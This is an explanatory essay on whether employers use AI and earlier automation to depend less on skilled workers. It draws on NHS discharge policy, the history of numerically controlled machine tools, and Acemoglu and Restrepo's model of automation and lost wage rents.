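# Why employers may use AI to depend less on skilled staff

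## What it means to depend on skilled staff

Automation is the use of machines or software to do work that people did before. Employers usually say they automate because machines are cheaper than workers or make fewer mistakes. Some economists, historians and sociologists have proposed a further reason. Skilled staff have power over their employers because the work stops or suffers without them, and a machine that takes over their decisions weakens that power. This idea is older than the computer, but it has attracted renewed interest because artificial intelligence (AI) systems now take on work in law, medicine and software that earlier machines left to trained people.

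Suppose, for example, that an elderly man on a hospital ward has recovered from pneumonia, and the hospital needs his bed for someone waiting in the emergency department. The first principle of NHS England's *Model discharge pathway* (2026), the national model for English hospitals, is that discharge is "a clinical decision, not an administrative one". The bed manager therefore cannot send him home to free the bed until a clinician agrees.

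The clinician supplies professional judgement, a decision by a trained person in a case that written rules do not settle. The manager could also read the man's temperature and oxygen level on his chart, but the chart does not show whether his breathlessness is the old kind or a new kind. Because the manager cannot make that judgement, the clinician has four powers that an easily replaced worker lacks.

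A skilled worker who is hard to replace can bargain over pay. Her bargaining power depends on each side's outside option, meaning what the worker or the firm would get if they stopped dealing with each other. A doctor with offers from two nearby hospitals has a good outside option, while a hospital whose only alternative is an expensive temporary doctor has a poor one. If the hospital has just built a unit around the doctor, it is also open to what economists call hold-up, in which one side uses the other's dependence to demand better terms after an investment. Skilled workers can use the same power to bargain over how employers use AI. The Writers Guild of America made generative AI a central issue of its 2023 strike. According to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), the resulting agreement denies AI-generated text the status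 of literary or source material, so studios cannot use it to cut a writer's credit or pay.

She can also leave and take what she knows with her. Much of it is tacit knowledge, which a person can use but cannot fully put into words, such as how to spot a patient who is about to get worse. Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) observe in *Expertise capture in workplace AI* that departing workers have always taken their judgement and methods with them, in memory and private notes.

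Discretion is a worker's freedom to decide how to do a task, or whether to do it. A clinician uses hers in ways that managers cannot check. If she keeps a patient in hospital for one more night, a manager can count the night but cannot tell whether she did so out of caution, out of habit or because she had a busy afternoon. Another clinician might be able to tell after examining the patient.

She can also refuse, simply by not signing. Economists distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control of the decision and often lies with whoever has the knowledge.

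### From judgement to written criteria

Hospitals have found a way to need senior doctors less often without using a machine. This is an example of codification, which means turning know-how into rules, records, software or trained models that others can use. Under NHS England's *Improvement guidance for writing a criteria-led discharge policy* (2021), a senior doctor reviews the patient and writes down the conditions for going home, with an acceptable range for each measurement. A nurse or therapist then monitors the patient and discharges them once they meet the conditions, without waiting for the doctor to come back. If the patient becomes unstable, responsibility returns to the doctor. If the patient is stable but misses a criterion, or a criterion is ambiguous, the nurse or therapist asks the doctor.

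NHS England lists medical and practical benefits of criteria-led discharge: shorter stays, patients leaving earlier in the day, and staff no longer waiting for a consultant. It also cites evidence that readmissions do not rise where wards choose the right patients and train their staff. The practice spread slowly at first. NHS England collected 150 hospital policies to learn from and found only five that were both criteria-led and in date. By July 2026 it had made criteria-led discharge the default for all teams.

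This makes the hospital less dependent on the senior doctor, because patients can go home on a Saturday when she is away. But somebody has to write the discharge criteria, and the hospital now depends partly on the nurse, who must be competent to take over responsibility for the discharge and can decline to do so.

Written rules also leave gaps. Under the government's *Hospital discharge and community support guidance* (2024), ward teams go through eleven questions about each patient twice a day, such as whether he needs oxygen or intravenous fluids, or has had certain surgery in the past two or three days. If every answer is no, they must actively consider moving him out. One question comes with a reminder to use clinical judgement for patients with certain heart and lung conditions, and the government accepts that "clinical exceptions will occur", as long as staff can justify them. When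 it kept these criteria in an earlier version of the rules, senior geriatricians told HSJ, a journal for health service managers, that the guidance could lead to more urgent readmissions, permanent disability and excess deaths. Doctors who fight a rule that narrows their discretion may be protecting patients, their own position, or both, and their motives are as hard to judge as an employer's.

Software can take codification further. NHS England gives AI a modest role in discharge, helping to prepare the documents. If software also checked the criteria and released the bed, nurses and doctors would face displacement, the loss of tasks or jobs to a machine, though losing a task need not mean losing the job. AI also removes a limit on what employers can codify. A doctor who writes discharge criteria has to put her knowledge into words, whereas a model can pick up patterns from the record of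 her past decisions without anyone stating them. Ekelhart and colleagues cite the rollout of an assistant to more than 5,000 customer-support workers, which had learned from the conversations of the most successful ones. Productivity rose by 15% on average, with the largest gains among novices and less skilled staff. The assistant improved the service, and it also made the best workers' know-how available without them.

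### A weak claim and a strong one

The weak form of the claim about motive is that employers know reduced dependence on skilled staff is one of several benefits of automation. This is hard to dispute. A manager who introduces criteria-led discharge to free beds is presumably also glad that one doctor's absence no longer holds up discharges.

In its strong form, the claim is that employers adopt machines to depend less on skilled staff even when output does not rise. In the 1970s and 1980s, Harry Braverman and the historian David Noble made a similar argument about factories, that managers wanted control of the work for its own sake. Adopting such machines can also be rational, because profit can rise when output does not. *Study* (Dizikes, 2026), an MIT News article on research by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, quotes Acemoglu as saying, "You can reduce costs while reducing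 productivity." It gives the example of a call-centre technology that is inefficient for the business but that managers may still install because it lets them cut wages. The firm may then be less productive but have higher net profits.

If the strong form is true, employers use some technology only because they want to depend less on skilled staff, whereas if only the weak form is true, they would buy much the same technology without that motive.

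### The ordinary explanations

The most obvious alternative explanation for employers' use of AI is lower cost. In a survey of managers reported by Fortune (2024), 48% said their companies would profit from replacing large numbers of workers with AI tools, and 45% saw a chance to lower salaries because the firm would need less human work. A commentator quoted by Fortune (2026) pointed out that hiring and firing are also slow and expensive, while a firm can add AI capacity almost instantly at any hour.

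Quality, or at least consistency, is another concern. NHS England complains of "unwarranted variation" in discharge between wards and between days of the week, and common criteria are an obvious remedy. According to TechInformed, early adopters most often told the US Census Bureau that they had used AI in 2016–2018 to make processes better or more reliable, replace outdated ones, automate labour tasks and widen their range of goods or services.

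Some employers cannot find enough skilled staff. Business at OECD, which represents employers at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, points to rising demand for skilled labour, very low unemployment and ageing populations. Forecasters once told students to avoid radiology because machines would soon read the scans, and now there are too few radiologists, as Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia remarks in Gizmodo's *The CEOs are No Longer (Publicly) Threatening to Replace Humans With AI* (2026). A hospital that cannot fill its vacancies may use AI to cover the work, without trying to weaken the staff it has.

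Lastly, skilled staff retire. If only one engineer understands an old system, the firm has a problem when she leaves. *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (2026), a study of 61 professionals, treats making expertise available to colleagues and future employees as a normal part of keeping an organisation running, but notes that workers may also want to protect their own roles. Ekelhart and colleagues worry about employers absorbing workers' judgement, but accept that employers have real interests: they pay for the systems, owe confidentiality to clients and have their own stake in pooled know-how.

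### Why the motives are hard to tell apart

From outside, most of these reasons are hard to tell apart from a wish to depend less on skilled staff. When radiologists are scarce, they also have excellent job options elsewhere, so hospitals would be likely to buy scan-reading software then, whether they wanted to cover the shortage or strengthen their bargaining position. More consistency usually means less discretion for individuals, and continuity means that the employer loses less when someone leaves.

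A machine can lower an employer's costs in two ways. It may do the job with fewer resources, or it may only let the employer stop paying a worker rent, the economists' term for pay above what the worker could earn elsewhere, not counting pay for scarce skill or unpleasant conditions. In the second case, production uses no fewer resources, and money moves from the worker to the employer. The accounts show the same fall in the wage bill in both cases.

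Staff can lose bargaining power without anyone intending it. Bruegel's *The impact of artificial intelligence on the nature and quality of jobs* argues that technology is a product of power in organisations and reproduces that power. On that view, the loss can come from many purchases that managers made for other reasons.

Disappointing results from AI don't show that an employer wanted something other than higher output, because a firm that bought AI early or was too hopeful looks the same from outside as one that bought it for control. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69% of the firms were using AI, and nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. But the same executives expected AI to raise productivity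 by an average of 1.4% over the next three.

### Evidence that helps

Three kinds of evidence can help show whether employers use AI to depend less on skilled staff: what the employers said, which alternatives they turned down, and whether adoption follows workers' power more closely than it follows productivity.

Executives occasionally state the motive outright. "AI doesn't go on strike. It doesn't ask for a pay raise," said Elijah Clark, a chief executive who advises other chief executives on AI, in a July 2025 interview reported by Nguyen (2025) in *'AI doesn't strike or ask for pay raise'* and by Landymore in *CEO Brags That He Gets "Extremely Excited" Firing People*. The quote shows that at least one executive has this motive, but it is weaker evidence about his clients, since Clark has a service to sell. Public statements also shift with the audience. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of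 Microsoft AI, called AI models "fundamentally labor-replacing tools" in 2024, but by mid-2026 he was stressing that he had meant tasks, not whole jobs. Gizmodo attributes the general change of tone among technology executives to the unpopularity of AI.

Surveys involve less showmanship but are still imperfect evidence of why firms use AI. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, compared the motives in that Census Bureau survey with later changes in output and inputs in the firms' industries. They often found no clear link, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*. Where firms had wanted to automate labour tasks, for example, use of capital rose, but TechInformed reports no statistically significant relative fall in labour's contribution to growth. The data are coarse, so some firms may have got what they wanted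 without it showing up in the figures. Bargaining power is not among the most common answers, perhaps because few firms think about it or few would mention it to a government statistician.

An employer can keep every worker and still depend less on each of them. In the OECD's *The employment impact of AI* (2026), few firms say that AI has played a major role in reducing headcount, but this does not show whether firms depend on their staff as much as before.

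The options an employer rejected are harder to find out about, but can be more revealing. Suppose a hospital wants beds free at weekends. It can pay consultants to work on Saturdays, let nurses discharge patients against written criteria, or buy software that makes the decision. If managers buy the software knowing that it costs more and frees no more beds, cost and quality don't explain their choice. Showing this takes budgets and minutes from the time of the decision, which employers seldom publish. Researchers can also ask employers directly what they would choose. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) randomly assigned companies to one of two imaginary situations. In one, the company needed long-term capacity for junior tasks that call for professional judgement and independent problem-solving, and was asked how likely it would be to use AI for them instead. Such an answer is closer to a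 decision than a stated motive is, though the company doesn't face the consequences.

Data on where employers automate can indicate their motives without relying on anyone's testimony. If employers automate to escape workers' power, they should automate jobs where workers are strong more than productivity would explain. High wages are not enough to identify those jobs, because they may reflect scarce skill, and replacing scarce skill saves real resources. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, therefore looked for signs of rent, which is pay above what workers could get elsewhere. They used pay gaps between industries and occupations among otherwise similar workers, the pay people lose when they lose a job, and quit rates, since workers seldom leave jobs that pay rent. In American data from 1980 to 2016, they found that automation had pushed the groups most exposed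 to it out of high-rent jobs.

This is good evidence of where firms automate but weaker evidence of why. The model behind it assumes that firms take wages as given and choose the cheaper way to do each task, so it includes no motive to weaken workers. A manager who looks only at the wage bill would produce the same pattern as one who hates depending on staff. Rents also measure only the power that raises pay. A nurse who can refuse to discharge a patient, or the only engineer who understands an old system, may earn no premium, so an employer could automate to stop depending on either of them without this showing in the wage data.

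## Taking decisions off the shop floor: scientific management and machine tools

Letters, company reports and interviews sometimes reveal a motive that wage data don't show. One of the fullest records comes from American metalworking after the Second World War. Engineers had two ways to automate a skilled machinist's work, and industry abandoned the one that relied on the machinist. Scholars who infer a motive from that choice draw on ideas about dividing work that date back to a book published in 1832.

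### Buying skill by the grade

Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed calculating machines, toured workshops and asked why dividing a job among several people made goods cheaper. In *The Economy of Machinery and Manufactures*, he argued that the main reason was that an employer who splits up a job can buy only as much of each grade of skill as he needs. A person who does the whole job must have enough skill for its hardest step, and the employer pays for that skill even during the easy steps. Adam Smith had left this out of his explanation, which credited practice, the time saved by not switching tasks, and the invention of machines.

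His example was pins. Four men, four women and two children spent a combined 7.7 hours or so making a pound of them, about 5,500 pins. The man who whitened the pins with tin earned 72 pence for a twelve-hour day, or 6 pence an hour. A woman fixing heads earned 15 pence a day, or 1¼ pence an hour, and her step took four of the 7.7 hours. If the employer pays each person only for their own step, the pound of pins costs about 13 pence in wages. If the whitener does every step, and works as fast as the specialists, it costs 7.7 × 6, or about 46 pence.

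The employer saves by no longer paying a six-shilling man to do fifteen-penny work, whether or not he wants to weaken his workers. But Babbage also saw that workers would lose bargaining power. Someone who has to learn only one step learns it quickly, so more parents put their children into the trade, and "the wages will soon fall". He thought the principle held for mental work too, and pointed to the French mathematician Gaspard de Prony, who had divided up the calculations for an enormous set of mathematical tables. There too, Babbage wrote, the employer can buy exactly the quantity of skill that each step needs.

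### From the workman's head to the planning office

An employer has to know the steps of pin-making to split it up, but in many trades only the workers knew the steps. Frederick Winslow Taylor, an American engineer who reorganised factories for a living, set out to change that in *Principles of Scientific Management* (1911). He described how even the most experienced managers left each workman to find the best method and hoped the man would use "all his traditional knowledge, his skill, his ingenuity, and his good-will".

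Taylor observed that a workman who found a faster method had good reason to hide it, because keeping it secret let him outproduce the others and earn more. His remedy was for managers to time each operation with a stopwatch, work out rules to replace the workman's rule of thumb, and teach the new rules to everybody. Managers would also take over all the work they were better fitted to do.

Taylor sought to codify what workers knew so that they could no longer withhold it. Yet in the introduction to *The Principles of Scientific Management* he presented this as a cure for "the great loss which the whole country is suffering through inefficiency". The two aims are hard to separate, because if workers' secrecy holds output down, an employer who cares only about output has a reason to end it.

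Harry Braverman, a former metalworker, combined Babbage's point with Taylor's in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). He argued that management under capitalism separates the conception of work from its execution. Planning and knowledge move to an office, and workers carry out instructions, which makes them cheaper and easier to replace. His book gave rise to labour process theory, a body of research on how employers control the work they have paid for and how workers resist. It also popularised the word "deskilling", meaning the redesign of a job so that it needs less skill.

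But Babbage's argument about cost could by itself explain much of what Braverman described, since splitting up a job is cheaper whether or not the employer cares about control. A better test of whether employers wanted control would be a case in which they could have automated the work and still left the knowledge with the workers.

### Two ways to automate a machinist

Noble's history *Forces of Production* (2011, first published in 1984) describes such a case. Machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, cut metal into shape. In the 1940s a skilled machinist worked from a blueprint, moved the cutting tool with cranks and levers, and judged by sight, sound and feel how the cut was going. Factories that made thousands of identical parts could build special machines for unskilled operators, but those machines cost too much for short runs, which made up most metalworking, so employers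 still needed skilled machinists for that work.

Record-playback copied a machinist's movements. Lowell Holmes and Lawrence Peaslee, engineers at General Electric, demonstrated their version in 1947. Someone cut one part by hand, or traced the outline of a template with a stylus, while sensors turned each movement into an electrical signal that was recorded on magnetic tape. When the tape played back, motors repeated the movements to within a thousandth of an inch. An unskilled operator could then load the metal and take out the finished parts. Noble compares the method to the later piano rolls that recorded a pianist's performance.

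Numerical control removed the need for a machinist to guide the cutting. A programmer in an office studied the blueprint, decided on every cut, speed and tool path, and described them in numbers. The numbers went onto tape, usually after a computer had calculated the many intermediate points along the tool path. A control unit at the machine read the tape and drove the motors, while the operator loaded the metal, started the machine and watched. The programmer had to specify in advance everything a machinist would have decided while cutting.

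The version of machine-tool automation that came to dominate began with John Parsons, whose Michigan company made helicopter rotor blades and needed accurate metal templates to check the blades' curves. His toolroom marked 17 points on each curve, joined them by hand and filed the metal to fit. His engineers then used IBM calculating machines to work out 200 points, and an operator drilled a hole at each one. The tolerance shrank from nine thousandths of an inch to one thousandth. Parsons next proposed using the numbers to position the drill directly, which would remove the operator and his errors.

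With record-playback, the firm needed a machinist for every new part. Erik Christenson, who studied automatic machines for Britain's Trades Union Congress in 1968, found only six record-playback machines in use. But machinists who recorded the program or set it up by hand kept control of the work and stayed on the same pay scale, whereas with numerical control the programmer took over the decisions.

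Record-playback did not benefit machinists as a group, however, because once the tape existed, the firm could run it without the person who had made it. Holmes's boss, Harry Palmer, called the system a "multiplier for the few outstanding machinists", which would let firms hire cheaper operators. Office workers face much the same prospect when employers record their work to train AI.

General Electric paid for its own record-playback project, and Holmes ran out of money before he could finish several improvements. The US Air Force paid for numerical control, first through Parsons and then through the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), whose engineers took over the project. When private buyers were still reluctant to buy in 1955, the Air Force ordered 63 numerically controlled machines, paid to convert another 42, and put them in its contractors' plants. Jack Rosenberg, who designed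 one of the control systems, estimated that this brought public spending on the technology to more than $62 million.

### What managers wanted

Noble argues that managers preferred numerical control because it took decisions away from machinists, and his interviews with General Electric people support this. "Management liked numerical control better," said Orrin Livingston, a consulting engineer on the record-playback project. He said managers could write down what they wanted, with "no need to get your hands dirty, or argue". Earl Troup, who worked on industrial applications, complained that with record-playback "the control of the machine remains with the machinist". Numerical control moved it to management, he said, "and why shouldn't we have control over it?"

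The company had recent reasons to care. In 1946 a strike closed all its American plants and won workers a rise of 18½ cents an hour. Lemuel Boulware, the vice-president behind the company's new labour policy, reportedly told managers that employees had come to think they were "in the driver's seat" and that this must be reversed.

These statements need to be treated with some care. Many of the engineers were looking back over about thirty years, and they were talking to a historian who intended his book to contribute to the labour movement. Air Force records that might have been used to check their memories no longer existed. General Electric was also mainly a seller of these controls, so what its customers wanted matters more than its disputes with its own staff.

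Documents from the time offer similar but less dramatic evidence. MIT's engineers wrote in their final report that the operator need not rank above a junior machinist. Parsons wrote that a simple way of entering the numbers would help establish a lower wage grade for operators. Shortly after MIT demonstrated its machine in 1952, M. S. Curtis of the toolmaker Warner and Swasey wrote to an MIT engineer that builders must make their machines automatic. He cited the rising cost of labour, "the increasing difficulty of getting mechanics" and workers' tendency to "slow down", but did not say which of these reasons would have been enough on its own.

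The clearest objection to leaving decisions with workers came from L. A. Leifer, an engineer at the toolmaker Gisholt, and concerned another machine, the Specialmatic. The engineer F. P. Caruthers designed this control in the late 1950s. It cut metal automatically but let the operator assemble the program at the machine from a set of punched steel keys. Leifer disliked that operators would choose the sequence and speeds, and wrote that the system "does not contribute to close production control by management".

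That complaint is about who makes the decisions, and it is the best single piece of evidence for Noble's reading. But Leifer also believed that tape control saved setup time, and the small firm behind the Specialmatic had too little capital to promote it. Unions did not take up the Specialmatic either. In 1960 Caruthers urged a United Auto Workers official to demand it, without result.

Managers could also want control over workers as a way to raise output. John Dutcher of General Electric recalled that Bethlehem Steel had asked for an automatic grinding machine because operators were deciding how much to produce, "say, only eight finished rolls a day".

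### Aircraft, computers and public money

Numerical control had advantages unrelated to any struggle over control of the shop floor. The Air Force wanted fighter parts with complicated curves and very fine tolerances, and by 1951 the aircraft maker Lockheed wanted a machine that could move along five axes at once, faster than an operator could steer it. A recording could repeat only what somebody had already done by hand or with a template, and it copied any error in the template. The motors added small errors during recording and playback. General Electric's prototype record-playback machine had about two hundred electronic tubes and looked unfinished. The company showed it mostly to toolmakers, not to the small workshops that might have used it.

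Even so, people from the Air Force, General Electric, MIT and the toolmaker Giddings and Lewis agreed at a 1951 meeting that numerical control was not ready, and Giddings and Lewis won the Lockheed contract with a record-playback machine. The company then switched to having a computer prepare the tapes from numerical data, partly to keep delicate electronics off the shop floor.

Thomas Edwards, who monitored the MIT project for the Air Force, thought this was the wrong direction. He argued that recording a machinist or a template would be much cheaper for machine tools, because cutting the first piece also made the program and nobody would need a high-speed computer. He lost to MIT's engineers, who were keen on digital computing, and to Air Force superiors who had already put money into their approach. Neither MIT nor the Air Force employed the machinists whose jobs were at stake, so a wish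 to weaken their own staff cannot explain their choice.

Noble concedes that military requirements and technical ambition inspired numerical control before control over production did. But he denies that those requirements were fixed. He points out that the Soviet air force accepted heavier parts and got its performance from bigger engines, and that a machinist could handle more than 90% of metalworking jobs anyway. On his view, aircraft makers may have needed numerical control, but most other firms would have been better off with a cheap machine that their own machinists could program.

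Those other firms were slow to buy numerical control. According to Rosenberg, MIT's work up to 1955 had not persuaded any aerospace company to risk its own money. Hearings in 1971 found that 95% of small businesses did not own a numerically controlled machine tool, and in 1973 fewer than 1% of American machine tools were numerically controlled. Britain had four numerical control projects in the mid-1950s, but their developers abandoned all of them when the expected market failed to appear (Hamilton 1997). As late as 1987, Kelley and Brooks were using a national survey, in *External Learning Opportunities and the Diffusion of Process Innovations to Small Firms*, to find out which types of firm had still not adopted programmable machines and what prevented them.

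This counts against the strong form of the claim about employers' motives. Managers may well have liked the idea of doing without machinists, but few would pay for it. Aircraft makers, however, were contractors spending public money, so they gave up little by choosing machines that gave them more control. That preference could have shaped what they bought, and so the technology that everyone else later had to choose from.

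Robots also fit Noble's reading poorly. Unimation, an early robot maker, built its machines on record-playback: a worker guided the arm through a task such as spot welding, and the arm repeated it. General Motors bought the first one in the early 1960s. Managers often argued that workers would drag out the job if they did the programming, but they bought the robots anyway because numerical control of a robot arm was then too expensive and too difficult.

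Nobody paid to develop record-playback far enough for a fair comparison with numerical control, so we can't know whether it would have served ordinary workshops better. Noble himself describes his account of what it might have become as speculation.

### Who programmed the machines

*Forces of Production* had a "distinctly polarized reception", according to the Society for the History of Technology's memorial to Noble. In an exchange in *The New York Review of Books*, B. Kuttner, the president of a tool and die company, wrote that aerospace firms, which kept programming away from the people cutting the metal, had less than 10% of the installed machines, and that in small job shops numerical control was the opposite of deskilling. Kuttner had a business to defend, but he also knew the kind of workshop that Noble had studied least. In the same exchange, the journalist James Fallows admired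 the history but found the implication that automation almost inevitably deskills "far less persuasive".

In his earlier essay *Social Choice in Machine Design*, Noble argued that those in power decide which machines are designed and bought, but that how the machines are used depends on struggles on the shop floor. A manager could buy numerically controlled machine tools to take programming away from machinists and still fail.

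Maryellen Kelley's surveys are the best evidence of what happened in ordinary plants. *New Process Technology, Job Design, and Work Organization* (1990) uses her 1986–87 survey of production managers at a random sample of manufacturing plants in 21 industries, stratified by size. It examines why blue-collar workers took on programming in some plants but not in others. Her model included technical and economic pressures, the plant's internal job structure, its arrangements for dealing with labour, and the wider organisation. If the machine alone determined who programmed it, the other three would make no difference.

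Kelley, in *Alternative Forms of Work Organization Under Programmable Automation*, concluded that white-collar and blue-collar staff in American plants shared control of programming. This fitted neither labour process theory, which would predict that managers strip workers of programming, nor the hopes of more optimistic writers that managers would hand it over to skilled workers. German firms that adopted computer-controlled machine tools were more likely than American ones to have the same person program and operate them. These findings make it hard to attribute the division of labour to the technology, and they leave employers more responsible for the choice. Employers' reasons remain unclear, since a manager may leave programming to machinists out of respect for their skill or because the plant is too small to employ a programmer.

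Access to programming also varied among the workers. Martin and Beach (1992), in *Technical and Symbolic Knowledge in CNC Machining*, questioned and tested 30 machinists, 8 machine operators and 7 engineers about machining with computer numerical control. Those who had begun by learning on the job were less likely to be involved in programming. The sample is small, but it suggests that even where machinists as a trade kept some of the planning, those who had learned entirely by doing could be left out of it.

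Wider reviews cast doubt on deskilling as a general trend. In *The Deskilling Controversy* (1987), the sociologist Paul Attewell criticised both Braverman's theory and the evidence for it, which relied heavily on case studies of particular trades. Such studies cannot show how skill is changing across an economy in which other jobs are growing. Paul Adler, a management scholar who reviewed the research on numerical control with Bryan Borys in 1989, argued that automation tends to raise the skill that work requires, though with many exceptions.

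Their argument is about whether skill fell, not whether employers wanted to depend less on skilled workers. When a better-educated programmer takes over decisions a machinist used to make, the average skill in the plant can rise while the machinist's bargaining position weakens.

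## Replacing workers who are paid above their alternatives

A machinist whose programming work moves to an office may keep his job but lose the extra pay he earned by being hard to replace. That extra pay also gives an employer a reason to buy a machine, even one that does the work no better than he does. Acemoglu and Restrepo built their model around this idea. In an article published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in May 2026, they found that automation had pushed American workers out of jobs that paid more than they could earn elsewhere, and concluded that the loss of these jobs cancelled most of the productivity gains from automation.

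### Where the extra pay comes from

Unions and licensing boards are familiar sources of rent, which is pay above what a worker could earn elsewhere. A union may win such pay in a contract, and a licensing board keeps out people who would do the job for less. An employer that has already spent money creating a position also gives whoever fills it bargaining power.

But employers sometimes pay rent without any pressure from workers. Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, started from the fact that an employer can't watch its workers all the time. If every firm paid the same wage and nobody was out of work, a worker fired for slacking could immediately get an identical job, so the threat of dismissal wouldn't deter her. A firm can make the threat effective by paying more than the going wage. But every other firm has the same reason to do so,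 and as pay rises they all hire fewer people. Unemployment then discourages slacking, because anyone who loses a job may wait a long time for the next one.

The lowest wage at which it is worth making an effort is, in their model:

wage = benefit + effort + (effort ÷ q) × (b ÷ u + r)

The wage needed to stop workers slacking depends on unemployment pay, the cost to the worker of working hard (measured in money), the rate at which the firm catches slackers, the rate at which people leave their jobs for other reasons, the unemployment rate, and how heavily workers discount the future. As unemployment falls towards zero, this wage rises without limit. Jobs that are hard to monitor pay more because slackers are caught less often. Firms that lose more from careless work, for instance because it breaks expensive machinery, also pay more. Equally able people can therefore earn different wages at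 different firms.

A hospital manager who can't check a clinician's reasons for keeping a patient overnight is very unlikely to detect shirking, so the clinician's discretion could earn her more than her next-best job would pay, even if she never bargains.

Acemoglu and Restrepo use a simpler version. Suppose a worker can always earn $20 an hour in a job that pays no rent. In her present job she could slack off and earn another $7 on the side, but she would have an even chance of being caught and having to take the $20 job. If her present job pays $27, slacking brings her $34 half the time and $20 the other half, an average of $27, so she may as well work honestly. At any lower wage she would do better by slacking. If the employer could catch her nine times out of ten, a wage of about $20.80 would be enough. An employer can therefore reduce the rent it pays by monitoring the worker better,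 without replacing her.

Economists have long objected that employers don't need to pay extra to discourage slacking, because a new worker could hand over a deposit and forfeit it if caught. Akerlof and Katz, in *Do Deferred Wages Dominate Involuntary Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, say most people regard this as the main theoretical criticism of such models. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that no contract of this kind solves the monitoring problem. If employers could easily use such contracts, this source of rent would shrink, though the rents from unions and licences would remain.

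### The cheapest way to do each task

Their main model does not depend on which of these explanations is right. It divides production into tasks that either people or machines can do, and gives each group of workers a base wage, which is what they earn in tasks that pay no rent. The wage for a task is the base wage multiplied by a wedge of at least 1. In the example, the base wage is $20 and the wedge is 1.35, so the wage is $27. Firms take wages and wedges as given and choose the cheapest kind of worker or machine for each task.

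Suppose that a machine can do the same work for $24 an hour. The firm buys it and saves $3 an hour. The worker moves to a job that pays $20. Firms in the model hire until the last worker adds as much output as she is paid, so the displaced worker adds $20 an hour in her new job. Society spends $24 an hour on a machine to free labour worth $20, so it is $4 an hour worse off. This is the worker's loss of $7 minus the firm's gain of $3.

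If the machine cost $18, the firm would save $9, the worker would still lose $7, and society would gain $2. She is no better off in this case, but the automation is efficient. At $28 the firm would keep her. So the waste occurs only when the machine costs less than her wage but more than her labour is worth elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo state the condition for inefficient automation as:

w × μ ÷ ψ > m > w × μ̄ ÷ ψ

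Here w is the base wage, μ is the wedge in this task, ψ is how much of the task a worker does in an hour, and m is the machine's cost for the same unit of work. The last term uses μ̄, the average wedge in the tasks that the group still does, because a displaced worker might find another job that also pays above the base wage. The example assumed that no displaced worker would. If the other jobs open to the worker in the example paid $25 on average, a machine costing $24 would save real resources after all.

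The worker and the firm would both be better off if she stayed for $23, but the model rules this out by fixing the wedge between her pay and her alternatives. A national union contract or a licence may stop her from accepting less, and an employer who pays $27 to prevent slacking would expect her to slack at $23. But Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge that the inefficiency goes away where the two sides can bargain freely over both pay and jobs. The inefficiency therefore depends largely on how rigid the wedge is, and on whether the employer can use the machine as a threat to lower it.

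Firms in the model are also more likely to automate high-rent tasks, even if engineers invent machines that suit high-rent and low-rent tasks equally well. A machine costing $24 will replace a worker who earns $27 but not a similar colleague who does the same amount of work for $22. Workers who lose high-rent tasks then crowd into lower-paid ones. Getting rid of overpaid jobs does not necessarily benefit the economy, because in the model high wages had already led firms to hire too few people for these jobs, and they are where another worker would add the most.

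### Looking for rents in American pay

To test the model, Acemoglu and Restrepo divided American workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, race or ethnicity, and whether they were born in the United States. Because nobody records directly how much of each group's work machines have taken over, they estimated it for 1980 to 2016. They assumed that machines replaced only routine tasks, and counted the work of the most routine third of occupations as routine. They estimated how much robots, specialised software and dedicated machinery had reduced the share of each industry's income that went to workers, then divided that loss among the groups according to who did the industry's routine work.

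Workers in the middle and lower middle of the pay scale lost 15% to 20% of their tasks by this measure, and people with postgraduate degrees lost few. For every ten percentage points of tasks that a group lost, its average pay fell by about 19% relative to other groups, after allowing for education, sex and changes in industry. Most of that fall could have happened even if these workers had earned no rents, because firms needed fewer of them. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated the part that came from lost rents in two ways.

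Their first method was to compare workers within the same group. The lowest earners probably receive no rent, so their pay should fall only as much as the base wage. Some higher earners do receive rent and should lose more. Losses should be smaller again at the very top if machines can't do some of the best-paid jobs. The data followed this pattern. In the version that adjusted only for changes in industry, a loss of ten percentage points of a group's tasks went with a pay fall of about 16% in the lower part of the group's pay range and 25% to 30% between the 70th and 90th percentiles. At the 99th percentile, the fall was close to that at the bottom. With the full set of adjustments, lost rents accounted for 3.7 percentage points of the 19% fall in average pay, which implies that the jobs lost had paid 37% more than the group's average.

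The second method used pay gaps between jobs, pay losses after losing a job, and quit rates. Differences in ability between people can't explain the pay losses, because that measure compares the same person's pay before and after. Quit rates help to rule out the possibility that a job pays more only because it is unpleasant, since workers would then have no particular reason to stay.

| Sign of rent | Estimated extra pay in the jobs lost |
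|---|---|
| Larger pay falls among a group's higher earners | 37% |
| Pay gaps between industries and occupations | 39% |
| Pay lost after losing a job | 20% |
| Few moves to another employer | 28% |
| Few voluntary moves into unemployment | 45% |

Acemoglu and Restrepo's central estimate is about 35%. Their five estimates vary widely, but all point in the same direction, which is reassuring. The two based on quit rates aren't fully independent of the others, since they used pay gaps to convert quits into money. Adjusting the pay-based measures for job quality, using a 1977 survey of working conditions, lowered the first figure to 28% and barely changed the next two. The pattern within groups also held when they allowed for the minimum wage and the decline of unions. They leave open how far outsourcing, trade and immigration destroyed rents in the same way.

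### Inequality and productivity

From these estimates, Acemoglu and Restrepo calculated automation's effect on the whole economy, including on workers who had to compete with the people it displaced. They attribute 52% of the rise in pay inequality between the groups since 1980 to automation, with 42 percentage points coming from lower demand for the affected workers and 10 from lost rents. MIT News describes the 52% as growth in income inequality, but the calculation covers only gaps in average pay between the 500 groups. It leaves out, for example, the widening gaps among graduates and any income from wealth.

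Men without a college degree fared worst. Automation lowered their real wages by an estimated 8%. The drop would have been 2.4% if no rents had disappeared. Women without a degree lost 2.2%, but would have gained 2.4% without the loss of rents.

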